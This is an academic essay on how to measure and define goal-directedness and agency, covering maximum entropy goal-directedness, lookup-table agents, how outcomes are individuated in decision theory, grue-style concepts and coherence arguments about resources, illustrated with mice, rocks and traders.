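MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the earlier paper doesn't define which variables are mechanisms. We can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them. They also wanted a score instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

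To calculate MEG for a known utility function U, we first work out what a system pursuing U would do. Agents can be more or less competent, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of average utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything more about the system. For a single decision, these policies have the form

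π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]).

Here, s is what the system observes, d is an action, and the sum covers every available action d′. E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of taking action d after observing s. The parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours useful actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. A negative β favours bad actions. When the system makes several decisions in a row, the calculation also includes later rewards.

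The score of the system's actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the sum covers all the system's decisions and n is the number of actions available at each. For each decision, the formula compares the probability that the goal gave to the actual action with the 1/n that a random guess would have given it. It then uses whichever β predicts best.

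Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives the mouse a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going towards the cheese. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. These are natural logarithms, so the scores equal 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

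Doubling all the utilities does not change MEG, because halving β gives the same predictions. An older method without this adjustment predicts the perfect mouse's behaviour with an average log-probability of −0.13 for utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 for utilities of 2 and −2. The mouse would seem more goal-directed just because someone had chosen a different unit.

A system's score ranges from 0, if it acts at random, to the sum of log n over its decisions, if it follows the only optimal policy. Ten separate choices by the perfect mouse would therefore score 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. A rock with one available action has n = 1, and every prediction gives that action a probability of 1. Its score is log 1 − log 1 = 0, which is also the highest score it could get.

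If we don't know the utility function, we can calculate the score for each candidate in a class and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues also let the observer choose target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and consider every utility function over them. Because scale doesn't matter, this example has only three to consider: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent.

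A system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect. Every policy then achieves the same average utility, and the most random policy chooses actions uniformly at random, so predictions based on the goal are no better than guessing. For example, a mouse scores 0 for wanting rain tomorrow. Every system also scores 0 for a constant utility function, for the same reason.

Utility functions constructed after the fact can still be a problem, because if the target includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out of the target. Their example is a language model, where measuring goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. Kosoy's measure instead penalises complicated goals.

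Leaving out the actions doesn't help if they can be inferred from the outcomes. Suppose we credit a rock with two actions, staying and rolling, and use its position as the target. "It wants to be here" then predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the rock scores log 2 = 0.69 at every step, as much as the perfect mouse. It scores 0 only if we decide beforehand that rolling isn't available to it. That decision seems reasonable, because nothing in the rock selects between staying and rolling, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

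Even using cheese as the target can give the strange result that the rock appears to avoid it. Suppose we treat the rock as able to go left, go right or stay, and the cheese is on one side. The rock always stays, so it always misses the cheese. A policy that avoids the cheese as strongly as possible chooses equally between the two actions that miss, so it gives staying a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a random guess. The rock therefore scores log 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

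| System | Target | Score | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that can only stay | Position | 0 | 0 |
| Rock credited with staying and rolling | Position | 0.69 | 1 |
| Rock credited with left, right and staying | Cheese | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Mouse that always goes left | Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Cheese | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Mouse that always goes towards the cheese | Cheese | 0.69 | 1 |

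MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for systems that do worse than chance. The third rock would then score −0.41, which wouldn't suggest that it was seeking cheese. The same correction matters for the thermostat. If the target is whether the room gets closer to 20 degrees, a working thermostat that always chooses the better of "on" and "off" scores 0.69 each time. If someone rewires the heater so that the thermostat always makes the worse choice, it still scores 0.69 unless we add the minus sign. We would miss the failure to adapt that Kenton and colleagues care about if we didn't compare the thermostat's behaviour before and after the rewiring.

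MacDermott and colleagues recognise this sort of problem. The score measures behaviour only in the situations that actually arise, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest also calculating the score in deliberately changed environments, but leave this to future work.

They also prove that an observer doesn't have to look far ahead to find evidence of a goal. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. A high score therefore doesn't distinguish means from ends, whereas cutting the connections does.

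### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it up an extra square. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

One experiment used policies that aimed for the goal but sometimes moved at random. One score was calculated using the real points, and another by training a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour.

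| Chance of a random move | Score with the real points | Score with the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to 0 as the behaviour becomes random. The scores for the real points are surprisingly low even at 10%, given that an optimal policy scored 37.8. This is probably because MEG models an imperfect agent as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these policies are as likely to step towards the cliff by accident as in any other direction.

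The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The policies were optimal for each version.

| Goal squares | Score with the real points | Score with the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies would do well at it. The figures mostly support this, although the score rises again from three goal squares to four. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour well. With one goal square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the real points did. The search uses a neural network, which can miss the best utility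 function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

These experiments are small. The method also requires the researcher to be able to try out different policies in the same environment, since a record of behaviour is not enough. This is easy in a simulated grid and much harder for an animal in the wild.

### Whether an agent needs a model of the world

MEG depends only on behaviour, so two systems that behave identically get the same score whatever is inside them. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) go further and require an agent to be able to build a model of the world, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably take the action with the highest expected utility.

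Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when it will probably rain. To compare the expected utilities of walking and taking the bus, she has to use the same information about the world twice, once for each option. They argue that a purely quantum system couldn't do this, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

A rock doesn't meet any of these conditions, and neither does a thermostat, because it only follows a fixed rule from temperature to action. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been has a simple model of the room, but it still isn't an agent in this sense if it never compares possible routes. A robot taxi that compares routes by time, cost and comfort comes much closer. Adlam and colleagues chose this concept of agency because they are interested in the kind of deliberation that people do, and they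 don't claim that it is the only useful one.

Such deliberation is difficult to infer from behaviour, as nineteenth-century experiments on headless frogs show. James reports that if someone puts acid on such a frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog often uses the left one. The physiologists Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes took this as evidence of purpose, arguing that a mere mechanism wouldn't switch feet, just as the trigger of one gun barrel doesn't fire another when the first is empty. James doesn't say whether their reasoning is sound. The frog might have a second reflex that moves the left foot whenever the acid stays on the skin. Two fixed rules would then explain the behaviour without a model of the world or a comparison of options.

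### A lookup table that behaves like a rat

If two rules can imitate a purpose in one situation, enough rules could imitate it in every situation. These rules could form a giant lookup table that gives a rat's next action after every sequence of experiences it could have. A robot rat that followed the table would behave exactly like the real one. It would get the same MEG score, and an observer could predict it just as well by assuming that it wanted food.

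It could also pass Kenton and colleagues' test. For histories in which the food has moved and the rat has found nothing on the left for twenty trials, the table's entry is "go right". To an experimenter, the robot would seem to be learning. A smaller table that used only what the rat senses at the moment would fail the test, as a thermostat does.

The robot's large table never changes, but neither does the real rat's complete policy, if a policy covers every history the rat could meet. The fixed table is therefore no reason to say that the rat adapts and the robot doesn't. The rat's behaviour adapts only in the sense that it follows one rule in early trials and another in later ones, and the experimenter decides what counts as a trial. The test depends on a division that the definition doesn't supply, so MacDermott and colleagues' complaint about mechanism variables seems justified here.

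Adlam and colleagues' conditions exclude the robot because it looks up its actions without predicting or comparing anything. Their main reply to the example is that no such table could work for a realistic agent. As with the machine that can twitch or stay still, the number of entries soon grows too large for anyone to build the full table. A table of practical size would have gaps, and in unfamiliar situations the robot could only use similar entries, which can go badly wrong when circumstances interact in unexpected ways. A system with a model can work out what is likely to happen in situations it has never met.

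This is a good reason to expect a model inside any real system that copes well with a complicated world. It doesn't rule out the imaginary table, because that table has no gaps. Adlam and colleagues also argue that anything which reliably selects the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each alternative. This seems too strong for a table, since the entry "rain, bus on time: take the bus" doesn't give the result of walking.

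A theorem in Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) partly supports this view. It shows that for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, someone who knew the optimal policy under every change in a large class could work out the causal structure of everything that affects the utility. The proof uses the points at which the best decision switches. For example, suppose one lever gives food with a fixed but unknown probability, and an experimenter gradually raises the probability for a second lever. If a rat that always chooses the better lever switches when the second reaches 30%, the first must also be at 30%.

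A table that gave the optimal action under all such changes would therefore contain a causal model, in the sense that a patient observer could extract one, but the robot still wouldn't use that model to choose its actions. Whether the robot is an agent then depends on whether agency requires a comparison at the time of acting. Adlam and colleagues assume that it does, without proving it, and accept that in non-quantum systems the distinction is a matter of degree.

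The table's history matters too. A thermostat's table has two entries, one for a cold room and one for a warm one, each with two possible actions, so filling it in at random would produce a working thermostat one time in four. Nobody could fill in the rat's table correctly by chance, so its entries must have come from something that had already responded to consequences, such as the rat itself or a programmer who had worked out what to do in each case. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the table together with the process that produced it would be an agent even if the table alone were not. A rock's table has one entry, "stay put until pushed", which is the same for any heavy object at rest, so it gives us no reason to look for a comparison of options in the rock or its history.

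## How finely outcomes may be distinguished

The rock's table has a single entry only because we count lying still on Monday and lying still on Tuesday as the same behaviour. If we counted them as different, the table would need a new entry every day. We also have to decide which differences make two outcomes count as different, a problem philosophers call individuation. That decision determines whether we learn anything about a system from the claim that it maximises a utility function.

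Suppose an experimenter offers an animal every pair from a list of foods, and the animal picks one food from each pair. Three foods make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of these fit a ranking, and the other two are circular, like Ann's choices. As the list gets longer, the share of patterns that fit a ranking becomes very small.

| Foods | Pairs | Possible patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking |
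|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million |

If an animal chose between every pair of ten foods by flipping a coin, its choices would fit a ranking about once in ten million attempts, so choices that fit a ranking are strong evidence that it isn't choosing at random. But this assumes that getting an apple when the alternative was a banana is the same outcome as getting an apple when the alternative was a cherry. If we treat them as different, the ten foods become 90 outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. Every pattern of choices then fits some ranking, so we learn nothing from finding one.

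### A round trip for $150

Richard Ngo discusses a similar case, taken from Yudkowsky, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

Ngo first takes outcomes to be states of the world at a single moment. A coherent traveller gives each state a fixed value and always chooses the action with the highest expected total, which counts the value of the resulting state and of the best that can follow from it. Suppose the traveller cares only about his location and his money, prefers more money to less, and could have stayed in any of the three cities for free. One of the cities must be at least as good as the other two, so he could only lose by paying to leave it. But he paid to leave all three, which no fixed values can explain, so he is incoherent.

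If outcomes are whole histories, the same traveller is coherent, as Ann was, because he may want the round trip itself. Tourists often pay for such trips. Ngo pointed out that no theorem requires a utility function to be about states instead of histories, and he knew of no compelling argument that very capable agents would care only about states.

Even if we consider only states, the traveller never returns to exactly the state he started in. He is older and has new memories, and the sun has moved. If we call his original state F and his final state F′, his choices show that he prefers San Jose to F, Berkeley to San Jose, and F′ to Berkeley, which is a consistent ranking. We can call him incoherent only if we treat F and F′ as the same, and none of the axioms requires that.

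In everyday life we ignore such differences without noticing. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would call your preferences incoherent, even though accepting leads to a slightly different state, in which you have an ice cream and remember refusing one. But we can't always ignore memories. A woman who crosses the road to read a bus timetable and then crosses back is standing where she began, but she now knows the bus times. We know which differences to ignore because we know what people usually care about.

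The traveller might also have changed his mind in each city, since the theorems don't require anyone to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo expects a very capable agent to avoid such changes, because they would lead to worse results by its present standards. He notes that a change makes no difference for an agent with no power to affect anything. The rock is an extreme case of this, and a utility function that changed every second would fit it as well as a fixed one.

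Ngo concluded that coherence is a real constraint only if we both sort outcomes by the features humans consider important and leave out goals that extend over time. He preferred to talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. He later added he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, though he still stood by the broad argument.

### Maurice and the mountains

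The philosopher John Broome raised the same problem about people in the early 1990s. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

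Maurice's choices form a cycle, yet his explanation makes sense. The usual solution is to split "home" into two outcomes, depending on whether staying there is cowardly. He then ranks staying home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying home as a coward.

Splitting an outcome can also make the common choices in Allais's problem coherent. Suppose $2,400 has a utility of 1, $2,500 has a utility of 1.04 and nothing has a utility of 0, except that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 has a utility of −1 because of the regret. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.9932, which is less than the 1 for taking the certain money. In the second pair, the 33% chance of $2,500 has an expected utility of 0.3432, which is more than the 0.34 for the 34% chance of $2,400. Both common choices therefore maximise expected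 utility. Without the split, the first gamble would have an expected utility of 1.0032, and anyone maximising expected utility would have to take it.

Broome realised that this solution works for any circular preferences, so requiring preferences to be transitive no longer excludes anything. Filipović illustrates the problem with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return but has peculiar feelings about particular pairs of shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences also form a ranking.

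Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires indifference between those that don't differ in that way. If refusing to go mountaineering really is cowardly, and this makes staying at home worse, Maurice can treat the two ways of staying at home as different. Herb presumably can't do the same with his Fiat shares.

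Broome (1993) used this result in *Can a Humean be moderate?* against followers of David Hume, who believe that a preference can be irrational only in combination with others. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A Humean can't accept a requirement of indifference, because it forbids some individual preferences. But without one, Broome argued, a Humean has to allow any pattern of choices.

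It seems no better or worse for a rock to lie on one part of a hillside than a metre further down. Broome's rule would then require the rock to be indifferent between these positions, as it is under the constant utility function. The rule would exclude the after-the-fact function, because nothing justifies the preferences it assigns to the rock. But we would have reached this result by deciding what is good for a rock, not by observing its behaviour.

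Filipović finds a similar difficulty with people. Suppose Maurice chooses mountaineering because he would feel silly if he refused and then watched a documentary about mountains at home. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether it is rational for him to mind, which is what Broome's rule was supposed to help us decide.

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier tried to keep Hume's view by allowing fine distinctions without making the axioms empty, but he found that some of the new preferences can't correspond to any choice. Maurice's new ranking puts "staying at home without being a coward" above mountaineering. Staying at home makes him a coward when he could have gone mountaineering, so nobody can offer him a choice between these two outcomes. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, and thinks Maurice can discover them by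 imagining the choice with the cowardice removed. If he would then stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If he chose in a circle only because he hadn't noticed he was doing so, or if he noticed but didn't care how the options were paired, he is irrational.

Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test too, since he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. Mamou objects that some reasonable people would fail it. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case, Rome is the outcome that should be split, and nothing suggests that she would ever prefer staying at home to mountaineering. Mamou allows that Dreier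 could test every comparison of this kind, but this would demand much more of the person choosing.

Mauricette is also a problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Her choices are identical to Maurice's, so we can't tell from them which outcome to split. Dreier could ask them both to imagine other choices, which isn't possible with a rock.

Broome and Dreier wanted to know whether preferences are rational. To find out whether something has goals, we can ask the easier question of whether a distinction helps us predict further choices. Maurice's fear of cowardice helps us predict that he will probably accept if someone offers him a parachute jump as the alternative to staying at home. Herb's feelings about three pairs of shares help us predict only his choices between those pairs. In another version of the example, Filipović has Herb expect Italian shares to do worse than German ones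 because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This is a bad reason to choose an investment, but it would probably help us predict how he would choose between an Italian bank and a German one.

Mamou thinks that a correct description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, so there are no further distinctions to draw. Mamou also thinks a separate theory should explain which descriptions are correct. Filipović suggests giving up the finer distinctions and accepting that preferences have to be transitive in some domains but not in others. Filipović's suggestion is more useful to an observer, who can fix a list of outcomes before the experiment and then see whether the choices fit a ranking.

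### Grue emeralds and the steps of a rock

We still need to explain why some distinctions seem reasonable and others strange. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise this question about predictions. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds that miners dig up in 2030 will be green if the first statement is true and blue if the second is.

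Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if someone examines them before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word that depends on a date.

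Goals can also change at a set date. Everything a rat has done so far is consistent both with wanting food and with wanting food until the end of 2029 and pebbles after that.

David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what words people have. He thought that, other things being equal, the right interpretation of a word or thought assigns it the more natural content. For example, if what someone says fits blue things and grue things equally well, we should interpret them as talking about blue things.

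Lewis thought we need a principle like this because absurd interpretations can fit behaviour perfectly. Suppose a guest is drinking tea, and the rest of the world might be in one of two states. Her experiences and behaviour are the same in both, but people she will never meet are happy in one and in agony in the other. On a sensible interpretation, she gives these worlds probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and utilities of 10 and −10, so the expected utility of drinking tea is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and utilities, the guest is almost certain that the strangers are in agony and is delighted about it, but the expected utility is still 8, so she makes the same choices.

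Objects can be more or less natural too. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Unlike the chunk, Bruce has a clear boundary, where density and chemical composition change abruptly, and he causes many more effects. The matter in the chunk also keeps changing.

By this standard, there is nothing strange about a rock, but there is about the claim that it values "the next step of being this rock". That phrase covers lying still all summer, sliding a few centimetres in a wet spring and perhaps splitting in a frost, but not the same slide by the rock beside it. These events share only the fact that this rock did them. The phrase is even worse than "grue", because observing emeralds in 2030 could show that they aren't grue, whereas anything the rock does will be its next step. Replacing the phrase with a list of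 what the rock has done so far would give us the after-the-fact function again.

However, natural content isn't enough to make something an agent. Mass and height are closer to the basic quantities of physics than mice are, so "lower is better" gives the rock a more natural goal than the ones we usually attribute to a cat. Lewis starts with a subject whose inner states respond to its senses and cause its behaviour, then asks what those states are about. His principle helps us choose between possible goals for a cat but doesn't show that a rock has any.

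### A book for a thousand years

Requiring goals to be about states and not histories could exclude the rock's strange goal, but it would also exclude some goals that people can have. Ngo's counterexample is an author who hopes that a book will find at least one reader in each of the thousand years after it appears. No one could tell from the state of the world at any single moment whether the author had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be missing or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of someone who wants to play all of a great song. Playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest wouldn't satisfy them.

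Whether giving a friend $20 keeps a promise depends on what you said last week. Ngo thinks that people who try to follow moral rules or be virtuous generally care about histories, and that almost everybody does so to some extent.

One could reply that the laws of physics seem to be reversible, so the exact state of the universe contains all the information about its past. Ngo answers that expectations about behaviour shouldn't depend on such fine details. He adds that if the exact state did contain all that information, preferences over states would have the same problems as preferences over histories.

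The author's goal depends on less of the past than an after-the-fact utility function does. If we record only whether anyone read the book each year, a thousand years have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible records. Keeping track of the author's goal takes one bit, to remember whether any year has passed without a reader. A function that favours one arbitrary record over all the others needs the full 1,000 bits. For a song of 300 notes, nine bits are enough to remember how far the player has got.

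We can also check whether the past makes a difference. If you had promised the $20 to somebody else, you would probably have given it to them. If we know a rock's shape, its position and what is supporting it, knowing how it got there adds almost nothing to our prediction of what it will do.

But a goal can require very little memory and still be wrong for a rock. "It wants never to have moved" also takes one bit of memory. This description fails because the rock does nothing to avoid being moved, while the author might print extra copies or leave money for a translation.

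### Whether "strange" depends on human concepts

Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people. A bee's choice between yellow flowers may seem arbitrary until someone photographs the flowers with an ultraviolet camera. So we can't define a strange goal as one that seems strange to us.

An agent's concepts could be much more alien than a bee's. A creature might, for example, write every sum of money as a fraction of a dollar in its lowest terms and prefer the fraction with the largest denominator. It would exchange a dollar (1/1) for 50 cents (1/2), that for 75 cents (3/4), that for 60 cents (3/5), and that for 61 cents (61/100). Even before we discovered the rule, we could notice that its choices between sums with different denominators always fitted a ranking. Once we knew the rule, we could predict those choices. But if the creature cared about the serial numbers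 on banknotes instead, its choices between sums might look random. So an animal whose choices don't fit a ranking may still have goals that concern something we left off our list of outcomes.

The best case for defining strangeness without human concepts starts from an idea in *Consequentialists*, that some patterns give influence over others. An organism can turn stored food into movement, growth or offspring, whether or not anybody has a word for food. Green and grue also differ physically, despite the symmetry in their definitions. An instrument that measures wavelengths can separate green things from blue ones, but to separate grue things from bleen ones it would also need a record of when someone first examined them.

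Lewis also connects natural properties with causes. The rapid movement of a hot pan's molecules melts butter. We could describe a second event, in which the pan contains whatever plays the role of heat in our world. Lewis denies that this is a genuine event, partly because whether it happens depends on things outside the pan, so he denies that it melts the butter. Being "the next step of this rock" also seems to cause nothing. If the rock rolls into a fence, its mass and speed break the fence, and another rock of the same shape, mass and speed would have broken it too. We could therefore call a distinction strange if changing it alone would have almost no effect on anything else.

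One objection is that we have to decide which influences count. A rock shades the moss beside it, diverts rain and shelters beetles, so its position has many effects. Udell is interested in systems that accumulate "patterns-that-matter", but deciding which patterns matter looks like the original problem again. Influence is also a better guide to what agents use than to what they ultimately want. If somebody reads the author's book alone in its 900th year and never mentions it, this may influence almost nothing, yet it is exactly what the author wanted.

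We might instead measure how natural a distinction is by the length of its definition in terms of fundamental physics. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this ranks distinctions in the wrong order. "Has a mass below 207.336 grams or above some enormous figure" is fairly easy to define in physical terms, while a physical definition of "green" or "breakfast" would be extremely complicated. But grouping very light things with very heavy ones is surely less natural than grouping things by colour.

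These objections show that there may be no scale of strangeness that everyone has to accept, but they give much less support to the claim that the rock has a utility function. The moss and the beetles depend on where the rock is, but not on whether being there was its "next step", so that distinction has no influence whichever patterns we count. Observers are more likely to disagree about the creature that likes large denominators, because one who looked only for influence might see it trade a dollar for 61 cents and conclude that it had no goals.

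## Which resources can serve as a test

Seeing a creature trade a dollar for 61 cents will make an observer doubt that it has goals, but only if she assumes that more money is better. John Wentworth argues that coherence results always need an assumption of this kind. Unless a system is better off having more of something, none of its behaviour can count as waste, and some utility function will fit whatever it does.

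### What money adds to the fruit trades

Wentworth's main example is money. More of it is better, all else equal, and amounts add up across decisions, so three one-cent payments cost Ann three cents. He calls money a measuring stick of utility because lengths along a ruler behave in the same way.

Ann started with an apple and a dollar and ended with an apple and 97 cents. The after-the-fact utility function gives 1 to this series of trades and 0 to every other history, including the one in which Ann keeps her apple and her dollar. It therefore ranks an apple and 97 cents above an apple and a dollar, which contradicts the assumption that more money is better. The function still exists, but an observer who uses money as a test has to reject it. The observer can conclude that Ann either has no utility function over fruit or doesn't always prefer more money.

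An observer can also infer a system's other preferences from how it spends the resource used as the measuring stick. If that resource is energy, and a bird uses energy to fly an extra kilometre to sleep in a more distant tree, the bird prefers that tree to the closer one.

Adding up spending across decisions can reveal waste that no single decision shows. Suppose a hospital administrator pays $700,000 to save a life in one ward and refuses to pay $400,000 to save a life in another. Each decision might be reasonable on its own. But if she had done the opposite, the hospital would have saved the same number of lives and kept $300,000.

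Wentworth's argument needs only the assumption that having more is better than having less. Economists make a similar assumption when they use Afriat's theorem to test whether someone's purchases fit a utility function. Several people who discussed Wentworth's argument pointed out that each extra dollar doesn't have to be worth as much as the last.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* reaches a similar result without money or trades, by assuming that utility depends only on the system's final state. Suppose a system can move between places A, B and C at every step but always stays where it is. If this policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, because a system that starts at A could have ended at B. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of places, so the policy is optimal only if all three have the same utility.

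This rules out every utility function except a constant one. A function that assigns 1 to place A would fit the system's record if the system happened to start there, but not what the system does when someone puts it at B. If the system does slightly worse than the best policy, the values of the places can differ, but only slightly. But if the steps along the way can have value too, every policy is again the best one for some utility function.

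A rock that could move anywhere and never did would therefore be indifferent between places. But real rocks can't move by themselves. If a system can reach only the place it is in, we can't infer from its staying there how it values other places, and any utility function over places fits its behaviour.

### Being pumped and missing gains

In a debate with Nate Soares, another AI researcher, Wentworth distinguished between a system's being impossible to pump for resources and its never passing up a guaranteed gain. People often treat these two properties as one, and Soares admitted that he had sometimes blurred the difference.

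Suppose a trader refuses to give a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to give a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can take anything from him this way, but if he had accepted both offers in that order, he would have ended up with one more mushroom than he started with.

A rock is an extreme version of this trader. It can't be money-pumped because it never trades, but it also does nothing to gain from any offer. If we measure gains in money, the rock passes up a sure gain whenever someone offers it a hundred dollars for nothing. But if the rock is indifferent to everything, the hundred dollars are not a gain for it, so it passes up nothing.

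Taking a bill that is lying on a rock isn't a money pump, because a money pump works through trades that the victim accepts, and a rock doesn't accept trades. If failing to resist counted as accepting, stealing from a sleeping person would also be a money pump. But a money pump is supposed to reveal a conflict between preferences, and such a theft doesn't reveal one.

Some systems much more complicated than rocks also pass up gains. Suppose Alice and Bob form a market that makes a deal only if neither of them loses by it. One offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice refuses. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob refuses. Accepting both offers would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob with what he had before.

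Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both offers, after which Alice would give Bob a pepper and each would be one pepper better off. Wentworth said this changed his view somewhat, but he didn't expect the pancreas and the thalamus, a part of the brain, to make side payments in energy. He thought competition strongly pushes systems to keep others from draining their resources, but doesn't push them as strongly to take every gain. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding pumps.

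This makes both properties awkward tests for agents. Requiring that a system be impossible to pump would count rocks as agents, and requiring that it take every certain gain would exclude many markets and probably many animals. It seems better to measure what share of the available gains a system takes. This would distinguish an animal that takes half of them from a rock, which takes none.

### Resources in an unfamiliar world

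An observer has to know what would be a gain before counting the gains a system takes. On Earth we have a good idea, because we know many agents and have seen what they use. Wentworth asks what program we could run on a simulation of a world with strange physics to find the resources in it. If resources are whatever agents find useful, the program has to find the agents first, which is circular because we wanted to find the agents by looking at how things handle resources.

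*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) makes precise the idea that resources are useful for many goals. Its model has an agent that acts in several regions of a universe. A resource is anything that makes more actions available to the agent, so technology can count as well as energy. Having more resources never hurts this agent, because it can leave them unused. It may therefore take resources from a region even if it doesn't care what happens there, for example by using energy to build solar panels that later replace it.

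The model starts with an agent, its utility function, its possible actions and a labelled set of resources. That is fine for working out what a powerful agent would do, but a program searching an unfamiliar world for agents would have none of these.

The program might not need real agents. It could place an imaginary controller somewhere in the simulation, let the controller determine what happens at that spot, and check which nearby quantities would let the controller bring about a wider range of distant results. Someone would still have to decide where to put the controllers and what they control. A commenter on Wentworth's problem raised the related difficulty that resources help you only if you control them. Fuel in an enemy's tanks, for example, makes you worse off.

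Another candidate is free energy, the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. Physicists can define it without mentioning agents, and it includes food, fuel and sunlight. But it would be a poor measure of money's value, since a hundred-dollar bill gives off no more heat when it burns than a one-dollar bill. It also includes energy that most agents can't use. A mouse, for example, can't fuse the hydrogen in a glass of water, though doing so would release an enormous amount of energy.

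The program could also use the idea in *Consequentialists* that some patterns, such as advanced manufacturing, give influence over others, unlike a peculiar style of dancing. This explains why money is a resource, since many people will do things in exchange for it. But the program would still need a rule for which influences count, as with the rock and its moss.

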